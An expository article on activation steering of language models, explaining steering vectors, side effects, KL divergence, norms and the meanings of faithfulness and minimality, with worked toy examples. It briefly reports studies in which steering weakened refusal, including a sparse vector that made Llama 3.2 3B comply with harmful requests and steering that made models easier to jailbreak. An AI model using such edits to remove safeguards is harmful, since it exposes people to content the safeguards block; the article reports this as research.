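# Objectives and penalties for activation steering: faithfulness, minimality and their trade-offs

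## How activation steering works and what it can disturb

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the weights learned in training unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, and it acts inside the model, unlike prompting, which changes only the input. Researchers have used steering to make models more or less sycophantic, to change how often they refuse requests, and to shift the topic or sentiment of their text. An edit that changes one behaviour tends to change others, so anyone who steers a model has to decide how much side effect to accept in exchange for the intended change. In some research, this trade-off is written as a mathematical objective, which is then used to choose the edit.

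### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Rome is in", after which the model should prefer "Italy" to "France". The models discussed here are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes such a prompt.

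The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a common test model in steering research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block. At the position of "in", the attention block can draw on the vectors at "Rome" and "is", which is how information about the city gets to the end of the prompt. The feedforward block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector.

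An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. The *residual stream* is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that what a layer adds to this sum persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. Steering depends on that persistence.

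After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model's activations have two entries and its vocabulary has three tokens: "Italy", "France" and "ruins". The final activation after "Rome is in" is $h = (2, 1)$, and the matrix rows for the three tokens are, in order, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives "Italy" a probability of 0.67, "France" 0.24 and "ruins" 0.09. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again to choose the next one.

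### Adding a vector

An *intervention* is any edit to activations while the model runs. The simplest kind adds a vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the *steering vector* and $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*, which sets the size and sign of the edit. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour that $v$ represents.

Suppose someone wants the miniature model to answer "France" and adds $v = (-1, 1)$ with $\alpha = 1$. The activation becomes $(1, 2)$.

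| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.19 |
| France | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.51 |
| ruins | 0 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.31 |

The edit puts "France" in the lead, as intended, but it also more than triples the probability of "ruins", a token unrelated to the choice between the two countries.

No one can find a good $v$ for a real model just by inspecting its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed $v$ from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued other text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition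 (CAA), which averages these differences over hundreds of pairs.

Each CAA pair consists of one multiple-choice question in two copies. One copy ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour (agreeing with the user, say) and the other ends with the opposite letter. The researchers record the residual stream at the position of that letter, at a chosen layer, and take the mean difference over the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

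$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right)$$

If one pair gives the difference $(2, 1)$ and another gives $(2, -1)$, the mean is $(2, 0)$. Averaging cancels the second entry, which differs between the pairs, and keeps the first, which they share. It keeps unwanted differences too if they are consistent, so if the sycophantic answers in the data are also consistently more cheerful, the cheerfulness stays in $v$.

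When the model answers a new prompt, CAA adds $\alpha v$ at every token position after the prompt. With the sycophancy vector, Llama 2 7B Chat endorsed a user's proposal to eat only dessert at every meal when $\alpha = 2$ and advised against it when $\alpha = -2$.

No step in this method penalises side effects. The formula for $v$ has no term for them, and Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them with $\alpha = \pm 1$ and picking the one that changed the target behaviour most. They noticed that larger multipliers degraded the text, so they restricted the range of $\alpha$ by hand. They tested the steered model's general knowledge afterwards, as a check. Only the choice of layer and $\alpha$ therefore limits changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

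*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) still uses this recipe. It takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of items, scales it to length 1 and adds it at layer 40, which leaves half the network to process the edit.

### Why one vector changes other things

In interpretability research, a *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents, and many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that, when features occur rarely, the networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, where activating one feature looks like slightly activating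 several others. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear what generalises from these tiny networks to real ones.

Steering changes the activation's component along a feature direction $f$ from $f \cdot h$ to $f \cdot h + \alpha\, (f \cdot v)$. The component stays the same only if $f \cdot v = 0$. In the miniature model, the row for "ruins" has a dot product of 1.5 with $v$, and its logit rose by exactly 1.5.

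In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the features that the steering was not aimed at. For a plain added vector, it equals $\alpha^2$ times the average of $(f \cdot v)^2$, so doubling the steering strength quadruples the damage. They also argue that feature directions in real models cluster, in which case two steering vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, their estimate of the damage closely tracked the loss of accuracy across six benchmarks. But the data points came from varying the steering strength, which alone would tend to make both rise together.

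Adding a vector at right angles to every other feature would still disturb them, because the model normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each block receives it. Ferrando and colleagues describe the version in Llama 2, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For example, $h = (3, 4, 0)$ has length 5, and adding 12 to the third entry increases the length to 13. The first two entries stay the same in the residual stream, but after rescaling the next block receives them at 5/13 of their former size. A large enough edit makes everything else at that position negligible after rescaling.

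The remaining layers then apply nonlinear computations to the edited activation. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracks the shifts that steering vectors cause in later layers. One layer on, the shifts were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The similarity then fell but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again in later layers. These vectors were trained, so the figures may not hold for CAA. How strongly a network amplifies an edit also depends on the layer where the edit enters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this by adding random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and recording how far the logits move per unit of disturbance. It treats the effects of steering as unpredictable at layers where this measure is high.

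An edit at a very late layer may have little effect. When Panickssery and colleagues took a vector from layer 13 of the 32-layer Llama 2 model and added it at other layers, its effect dropped steeply from around layer 17.

CAA also adds the same vector for every input, even though activations differ in size and context between inputs. According to *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), ignoring these differences can distort useful directions.

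All of this concerns a single prediction. A model that writes a paragraph makes hundreds, and each depends on the tokens before it:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1)\, P(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Once the steered model has written "France", it predicts every later token from a text that places Rome in France, even if the steering stops there. Small shifts also add up over many tokens. If steering gave each token an independent 2% chance of differing from what the unsteered model would have written, the chance of at least one difference in 100 tokens would be $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

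### Measuring the disturbance and the edit

To limit side effects, a researcher needs a number for them. The usual one for changes in output is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

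It is not symmetric. Suppose the original model gives two tokens the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.5 each. With the steered distribution first,

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats.}$$

With the original distribution first,

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

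KL divergence averages the log-ratio of two distributions, weighted by the first. Putting the steered model first therefore gives a large penalty when steering moves probability onto tokens that were unlikely under the original model. For example, if the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the steered model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 2.76 with the steered model first and 0.69 with the original model first. Stoehr and colleagues put the steered distribution first.

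The size of the edit itself calls for a different measure, a *norm* of the vector. For $(3, 0, -4)$:

- The $\ell_0$ norm counts the entries that are not zero, which gives 2.
- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values, $3 + 4 = 7$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

The vector $(5, 0, 0)$ has the same $\ell_2$ norm, but its $\ell_1$ norm is only 5 and its $\ell_0$ norm is 1. A researcher who wants edits in few places will therefore prefer it, while one who cares only about length will have no preference. Doubling a vector doubles its $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms but does not change its $\ell_0$ norm, which is why mathematicians call $\ell_0$ a pseudonorm.

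The length of a steering vector is hard to interpret without the length of the activation it is added to, and residual stream activations generally get longer from layer to layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer, which makes steering strengths comparable across layers and models.

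### Trading effect against side effects

Measuring effect and damage with one number each usually doesn't settle which intervention to choose, because the strongest intervention is rarely the least damaging. An intervention is on the *Pareto frontier* if no available alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. The table below lists five invented interventions. Its last three columns show the effect minus $\lambda$ times the damage, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to damage.

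| Intervention | Effect | Damage | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | **0.10** | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 | **0.45** | 0.475 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.20 | −1.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.30 | −2.30 | 0.40 | **0.55** |

B has more effect than C and does less damage, so nobody has a reason to use C. The other four make up the frontier, and choosing among them is a matter of what one is willing to pay. The weighted columns show one way to settle it. In general form,

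$$\max_{\theta} \; E(\theta) - \lambda_1 D_1(\theta) - \lambda_2 D_2(\theta) - \cdots$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever the researcher leaves open (the entries of $v$, the layer, the strength), $E$ is the effect, each $D$ is a penalty and each $\lambda$ is a *penalty weight*. Stoehr and colleagues use this form with two penalties, one for changes to the output distribution and one for the size of the intervention's parameters.

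The alternative is to maximise the effect under a limit:

$$\max_{\theta} \; E(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Raj applies it to CAA. With the vector and layer already fixed, he tries strengths between −2 and 2 and rules out any whose estimated accuracy loss, with a margin for sampling error, exceeds a set budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks. From the rest, he keeps the strength with the largest behavioural gain. Zero is among the candidates, so the procedure can leave the model unsteered. Nguyen and colleagues instead fix how closely the edited activation must align with the target direction, and minimise the damage.

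The two forms can select different interventions. With a damage limit of 0.20, the best choice in the table is D. No penalty weight selects D, because $\lambda$ would have to be below 1/3 for D to beat B and above 1.5 for D to beat E. A weight is also harder to set than a limit because it is an exchange rate, often between units as different as logits and nats, while a limit is in the same units as the damage.

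## What faithfulness and minimality mean

Stoehr and colleagues call an intervention *faithful* if it does not affect unrelated tokens, and *minimal* if it edits activations in only a few places. They took both terms from research on circuits, where they had other meanings, and later authors have added further meanings. As a result, "faithful" can refer to different measurements in different papers.

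### The original sense in circuit research

A *circuit* is the part of a model that carries out one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's logit, and the average difference was 3.56.

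Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, the units inside an attention block that each move information between positions. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps what such sentences have in common and removes the information about which name is the answer. With $F(M)$ for the average score of the full model and $F(C)$ for the score of the circuit on its own, they found

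$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

or 13% of 3.56. A circuit is faithful in this sense if the difference is small, meaning that it performs the task about as well as the full model.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no head that is irrelevant to the task. Removing one head at a time is a poor test of this, because the model has backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, since other heads took over. They therefore removed each head $v$ after first removing some other set of heads $K$, and measured

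$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The circuit passes if, for every head, there is some set $K$ of other heads such that removing the head after removing $K$ changes the score substantially. For every head, this change reached at least 1% of the original score. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough. Removing the first has no effect while the second remains but a large effect once the second is gone, so both belong in the minimal circuit. Minimality here means that every part matters under some condition, not that the circuit is as small as possible.

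Wang and colleagues also used a third criterion, completeness, which Stoehr and colleagues did not carry over to steering. It requires the circuit and the full model to still match when the same heads are removed from both. In the worst case found by a search, removing a set of heads left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original score. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour well and still be a poor account of how the model produces it.

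Circuit researchers also disagree on how to measure faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define a faithfulness test, including whether to replace the removed parts of the model with zeros, averages, noise or activations from another prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) allows any measure of the difference between circuit and model, including the KL divergence between their outputs. Stoehr and colleagues also use KL divergence, but to compare a different pair of models.

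### Preserving unrelated outputs

In circuit analysis, faithfulness means that a stripped-down model still matches the full model on the behaviour being studied. Steering is meant to change that behaviour and nothing else, so faithfulness there has to mean that the steered model otherwise behaves like the unsteered one.

In the miniature model from the previous section, the vector $(-1, 1)$ was not faithful, because it also raised the probability of "ruins". Adding $(2, 4)$ instead gives the logits 4, 5 and 3. The probabilities of "Italy" and "France" swap exactly, to 0.24 and 0.67, and "ruins" stays at 0.09.

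*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test for this in real models. It compares how far steering shifts the log-probability of correct answers with how far it shifts that of random control tokens. Let $T = 1$ for a target token and 0 for a control token, and let $S = 1$ with steering and 0 without. The model is then

$$\ln p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 T S$$

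Here $\beta_2$ is the shift that all tokens share and $\beta_3$ is the extra shift on the targets. With "France" as the target and "ruins" as the control, the vector $(-1, 1)$ gives $\beta_2 = 1.23$ and $\beta_3 = -0.50$, so it raises the log-probability of "ruins" more than that of "France". The vector $(2, 4)$ gives $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 1$.

For whole behaviours, as opposed to single tokens, Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the name *specificity* and note that others call it locality or selectivity. They take any measure $m$ of something that steering should leave alone and compute the difference between the steered model $\mathcal{M}'$ and the original $\mathcal{M}$:

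$$\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})$$

The result depends on what $m$ covers, and they distinguish three cases. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Control specificity concerns behaviour close to the target. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity requires the model to maintain this nearby behaviour under changed conditions, such as when a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safeguards) precedes the harmful request.

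In experiments on excessive refusal, every steering method tested preserved the models' general abilities and their refusal of plainly harmful requests, but made them substantially easier to jailbreak. Someone who tested only general abilities, as most earlier studies did, would have called these interventions faithful. No one can test everything a model should keep doing, so a claim that steering preserves behavior is supported only for the outputs someone checked.

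### Recovering the effect of steering

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, apply the circuit sense of faithfulness to a steered model. They steer three small models towards or away from refusing requests and look for the connections between blocks that carry the effect of the vector to the output. Their measure is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

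At each position where the steered and unsteered models prefer different next tokens, $m$ is the logit of the steered model's choice minus the logit of the unsteered model's choice. $m(M)$ is its value with full steering, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its value without steering, when every connection carries its unsteered activations. $m(C)$ is its value when only the connections in the circuit $C$ carry steered activations.

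If $m(\emptyset) = -2$, $m(M) = 3$ and $m(C) = 2.25$, the circuit recovers $4.25 / 5 = 0.85$ of the effect. Cheng and colleagues set 0.85 as their threshold for calling a circuit faithful. In Gemma 2 2B, 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to reach that threshold, as were about 8% and 11% of connections in the other two models. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

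The ratio can go above 1 because the parts of the model outside a circuit may weaken the behaviour. GPT-2 small, for instance, has heads that lower the score of the right name, so a circuit without them can score higher than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), $m(\emptyset)$ is the score of a model with all its attention heads ablated, which is much more damaged than an unsteered model. The circuit of Wang and colleagues kept 87% of the full score, which equals the ratio only if the baseline scores zero. If the baseline scored 1, the ratio would be $2.10 / 2.56 = 0.82$.

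High recovery does not show whether steering has side effects, because the measure counts every position where the two models' top tokens differ, whatever the reason. If a refusal vector also garbled the model's grammar, a circuit that reproduced the garbling would score better than one that did not.

### Matching the effect of a prompt

Telling a model in its prompt to be sycophantic changes its activations, much as a steering vector does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, call a steering method faithful if it causes the same changes. They run the model on the same response with and without the instruction and subtract the activations, which gives the prompt's change $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$. They then do the same for the steering method and compute the *relative root mean squared error*:

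$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert_2}$$

Steering that copies the prompt's effect perfectly scores 0. Without steering, $\Delta_{\text{steer}} = 0$ and the score is 1, so a method that scores 1 is no closer to the prompt's effect than an unsteered model. Suppose the prompt changes an activation by $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Steering that adds $(3, 0)$ misses by 4 and scores $4/5 = 0.8$. Steering that adds $(9, 12)$ has the right direction but three times the length, so it misses by 10 and scores $10/5 = 2$.

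When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy, methods that edit a single layer scored above 1 at that layer. Part of the reason is that a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and barely on others, while the usual steering vector has the same length at every token. Suppose the steering vector has length 4 and points in the same direction as the prompt's change. The score is 0.5 where the prompt's change has length 8, but 7 where it has length 0.5. In later layers the scores fell below 1, which Heyman and Vandeputte interpreted as the model partly reverting to its normal processing.

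A method trained to imitate the prompt at every layer did much better. From layer 10 onwards, it was closer to the prompt than other prompts with the same meaning were.

A method can copy a prompt's activations and still steer poorly. On a test of formatting instructions with the model Phi-3-mini, a single-layer method trained to copy the prompt's activations followed 29.3% of the instructions. The same method followed 62.8% when trained only to make the prompted response likely. On personality traits, copying the activations worked better. A faithful copy also reproduces the prompt's side effects. On the formatting test, the instruction itself lowered Phi-3-mini's coherence score from 92.4 to 84.6, so an edit that matched it perfectly would lower the score by the same amount.

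"Faithfulness" also has meanings that have little to do with side effects. Goyal and Daumé study "faithfulness hallucinations", where an answer ignores the text supplied with the question. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "intervention-faithful" when edits along it change the output as expected. Other researchers study the separate question of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer.

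### What a minimal edit keeps small

Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal when it has no unnecessary parts. In steering, a minimal edit is one that keeps some quantity small, and papers differ on which quantity.

Stoehr and colleagues define minimality as editing activations in few locations, where each location is a layer, a token position and a point within the layer. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the number of individual neurons to edit and picks those with the largest expected effect. The choice of unit greatly affects how small a set of locations appears. For example, the circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position, because most of those heads matter at only one position in the sentence.

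**The number of parameters.** Stoehr and colleagues compare two ways of editing GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on a prompt of 19 tokens. Adding a vector at each of the $48 \times 19 = 912$ locations takes 1,459,200 parameters, because each vector has 1,600 entries. Multiplying each activation by a scalar takes only 912. Both methods can edit all 912 locations, so using fewer parameters doesn't necessarily mean editing fewer locations. A single parameter can also make a large change, since a scalar of −1 reverses an activation and so moves it by twice its length.

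One measure of minimality is the number of nonzero entries in the steering vector. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of the entries in their refusal vectors to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a vector with 9 of its 3,072 entries left worked nearly as well as the full vector at getting the model to comply with harmful requests. They still add the vector at every token, so the number of positions stays the same.

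**The length of a steering vector** can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the model's activations. Raj compares it with the average length of the residual stream. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead rescales the vector to the size of a natural change, the difference between the model's activations on correct and on shuffled inputs. If steering works only at several times that size, it is pushing the model further than the natural change would.

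**Change to other features.** COAST, the method with which Nguyen and colleagues minimise damage at a fixed alignment, also keeps the length of the activation constant. The quantity it minimises is

$$(x - \hat{h})^\top \Sigma\, (x - \hat{h})$$

in the notation of *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026). Here $\hat{h}$ is the old activation and $x$ the new one, both scaled to length 1, and the matrix $\Sigma$, estimated from a reference set of activations, weights the changes to other features.

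Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measure minimality by the change to the model's output. They penalise an approximation of the KL divergence that the steering vector causes, and not the vector's length. An edit of any length incurs no penalty if it raises all logits equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. They add a separate vector at every generated token, so a 100-token answer from a model with 4,096-dimensional activations would require 409,600 parameters. An edit at every generated token is hardly minimal by the standards of Stoehr and colleagues. Entesari and colleagues use "minimally invasive" to mean roughly what Stoehr and colleagues mean by "faithful".

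### Edits that are minimal by one measure only

*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) edits one of the 294,912 neurons in the feedforward blocks of Qwen3.5-4B. The edit applies at every position in the prompt and the response. At a dose of 0.3, it adds a vector to the residual stream that is 30% as long as a typical activation there. If that vector is at right angles to the activation, the activation's length grows by only 4.4%, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} = 1.044$. The edit is therefore tiny if one counts neurons, large if one measures the added vector, and moderate if one compares the activation's length before and after.

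Making few edits can conflict with making small edits. In a hypothetical example, one intervention adds a vector of length 10 at just one of the 912 locations in GPT-2 XL, while another adds a vector of length 0.1 at every location. Each vector's length is spread evenly over its 1,600 entries.

| Measure | One edit of length 10 | 912 edits of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations edited | **1** | 912 |
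| Sum of absolute entries ($\ell_1$) | **400** | 3,648 |
| Length of all entries as one vector ($\ell_2$) | 10 | **3.02** |
| Largest edit at any location | 10 | **0.1** |
| Entries of at least 0.01 in absolute value | 1,600 | **0** |

The large edit is more minimal by the first two measures, and the scattered edits are more minimal by the other three. The last row uses the cut-off of Stoehr and colleagues, who evaluate minimality by treating parameters below 0.01 as negligible and counting the rest. Each entry of the scattered edits is 0.0025, so this measure counts none of them, even though the edits span the whole model. Their combined effect may not be negligible. If the 48 edits at one token position all point the same way and no later layer removes them, they add up to a vector of length 4.8 by the last layer, and the same happens at the other 18 positions.

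None of these measures takes the output into account. The miniature model has only one activation to edit, which leaves just the choice of vector:

| Added vector | Length | Italy | France | ruins | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1)$ | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| $(2, 4)$ | 4.47 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

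The vector $(2, 2)$ is twice as long as $(-1, 1)$, but it changes the output far less because it raises the logits of both countries by the same amount. The vector $(2, 4)$ is the longest of the three and the only one that makes "France" the answer without disturbing "ruins". Choosing between the two edits that produce "France" by length alone would select $(-1, 1)$, which does disturb "ruins". KL divergence ranks those two correctly, but it still assigns 0.42 nats to the edit with no side effects because it counts the intended swap as a change.

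A claim that an intervention is minimal therefore needs a named measure, and usually a unit and a scale. Others can check and compare claims such as "one of 912 locations" and "30% of the median residual stream norm."

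## An objective with three terms: effect, faithfulness and minimality

In October 2024, Stoehr and colleagues were the first to state steering as an objective with terms for effect, faithfulness and minimality. They wrote each term as a formula and trained interventions to maximise the sum. They wanted to interpret models as much as to control them. Many interpretability methods score each part of a model for its influence on a prediction but don't check that the high-scoring parts can steer the model. Many steering methods work well but edit the whole model, which reveals little about where a behaviour comes from. An edit that met all three aims would change the prediction and also show which locations matter for it.

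The evidence is small in scale. The largest model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks are synthetic.

### Vectors, scalars and dynamic scalars

Within a layer, an edit can act on the output of the attention block, the output of the feedforward block or the residual stream after both. Stoehr and colleagues call these points sites and write $\beta$ for the steering strength.

They compare two main kinds of intervention. The first adds a trained vector $v_k$ to the activation $h_k$ at every location $k$:

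$$h_k' = h_k + \beta v_k$$

The second, *activation scaling*, multiplies each activation by a number that depends on one trained scalar $a_k$:

$$h_k' = h_k (1 + \beta a_k)$$

With $a_k = 0.5$, the activation grows by half at $\beta = 1$ and shrinks by half at $\beta = -1$. For the 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL described earlier, scaling uses 912 parameters, compared with 1,459,200 for the vectors.

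Multiplying the activation by a single scalar gives little control over the output. In the miniature model from the first section, the activation $(2, 1)$ gives "Italy" a logit of 2, "France" 1 and "ruins" 0. Scaling the activation scales all three logits by the same number, so only a negative number puts "France" above "Italy". Multiplying by −1 gives logits of −2, −1 and 0, which puts "France" above "Italy" but makes "ruins" the most likely token, with a probability of 0.67.

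Several scalars together can do more because they change how much each block contributes relative to the others. Suppose the activation $(2, 1)$ is the sum of $(2, 0)$ from the attention block and $(0, 1)$ from the feedforward block. Scalars of 0.5 and −1 on these two outputs change the sum to $(3, 0)$ at $\beta = 1$ and $(1, 2)$ at $\beta = -1$. Adding $\beta v$ to the sum, with $v = (1, -1)$, gives the same activations at both values of $\beta$.

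Both kinds of parameter belong to fixed token positions, so an intervention trained on 19-token prompts only fits other 19-token prompts, preferably with the same sentence structure. To get round this, Stoehr and colleagues also tried *dynamic scalars*, which they compute from the activation itself:

$$a_k = g \cdot \frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert_2}$$

Each layer and site has one trained vector $g$, shared by all token positions. If $g = (1, -0.5)$ and $h_k = (3, 4)$, then $a_k = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and at $\beta = 1$ the activation becomes $(3.6, 4.8)$. Activations with a positive component along $g$ get stronger, and those with a negative component get weaker. In GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, dynamic scalars take $48 \times 1600 = 76{,}800$ parameters, regardless of prompt length.

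### Rewarding the effect at both signs

Each training example consists of a prompt, a correct next token $c$ and a wrong one $w$. The intervention should make the model prefer $c$ at $\beta = 1$ and $w$ at $\beta = -1$. Write $z^{+}$ for the logits at $\beta = 1$ and $z^{-}$ for those at $\beta = -1$. The effectiveness term, averaged over $N$ examples, is

$$E_m = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \max\big(0,\; z^{+}_{w} - z^{+}_{c} + m\big) + \max\big(0,\; z^{-}_{c} - z^{-}_{w} + m\big) \Big]$$

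This is a negated two-sided *hinge loss*, so its maximum is 0. The first part is zero once the correct token leads by at least the margin $m$ at $\beta = 1$, and the second is zero once the wrong token leads by at least $m$ at $\beta = -1$. Larger leads don't increase the objective further. The more common objective, the plain difference between the two logits, has no such limit, so maximising it favours ever larger edits.

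Take "Italy" as the correct token, "France" as the wrong one, $v = (1, -1)$ and a margin of 2. At $\beta = 1$ the activation is $(3, 0)$, so the logits of "Italy" and "France" are 3 and 0. At $\beta = -1$ the activation is $(1, 2)$ and the logits are 1 and 2. Then

$$E_2 = -\big[\max(0,\; 0 - 3 + 2) + \max(0,\; 1 - 2 + 2)\big] = -(0 + 1) = -1$$

The unsteered model has logits of 2 and 1 at either sign, which gives $-(1 + 3) = -4$.

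To bring the −1 up to 0, "France" has to lead by 2 at $\beta = -1$. The unsteered model favours "Italy" by 1, so the edit has to shift the gap by 3. The current vector shifts it by 2, so it must become 1.5 times as long. But then "Italy" leads by 4 at $\beta = 1$, twice the required margin. An edit that works about equally in both directions always overshoots on the side the unsteered model already favours, and it overshoots more when that model is more confident. This overshoot doesn't change the two-sided loss, but the next term penalises it.

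### The two penalties and their sum

The faithfulness term is the KL divergence between the steered distribution and the original distribution $P$, with a minus sign, again at both signs of $\beta$:

$$F = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{+} \,\|\, P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{-} \,\|\, P) \Big]$$

For $v = (1, -1)$ the divergence is 0.23 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = -1$, so $F = -0.74$. The 0.23 nats is the penalty for making the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

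The objective needs this term because the hinge loss depends on only two tokens. A single scalar $a = 2$ on the whole activation multiplies it by 3 at $\beta = 1$ and by −1 at $\beta = -1$. It orders "Italy" and "France" correctly both times, so its hinge loss is zero with a margin of 0, even though the top token at $\beta = -1$ is "ruins". Its divergence there is 1.15 nats, more than twice that of the vector. The term also penalises the intended shift between the two answers, a flaw that later penalties address.

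The minimality term is the $\ell_1$ norm of the trained parameters, with a minus sign:

$$M = -\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Stoehr and colleagues note that counting nonzero parameters would reward sparsity more directly but is difficult to optimise. They chose the $\ell_1$ norm because it also pushes parameters towards zero. The full objective is

$$\Psi = E_m + \lambda_F F + \lambda_M M$$

For $v = (1, -1)$, with a margin of 2 and both weights at 1, the objective is $-1 - 0.74 - 2 = -3.74$. The unedited model scores −4, so the edit is slightly better. If $\lambda_M$ is raised to 10, the edit scores −21.74, which is far worse than the unedited model.

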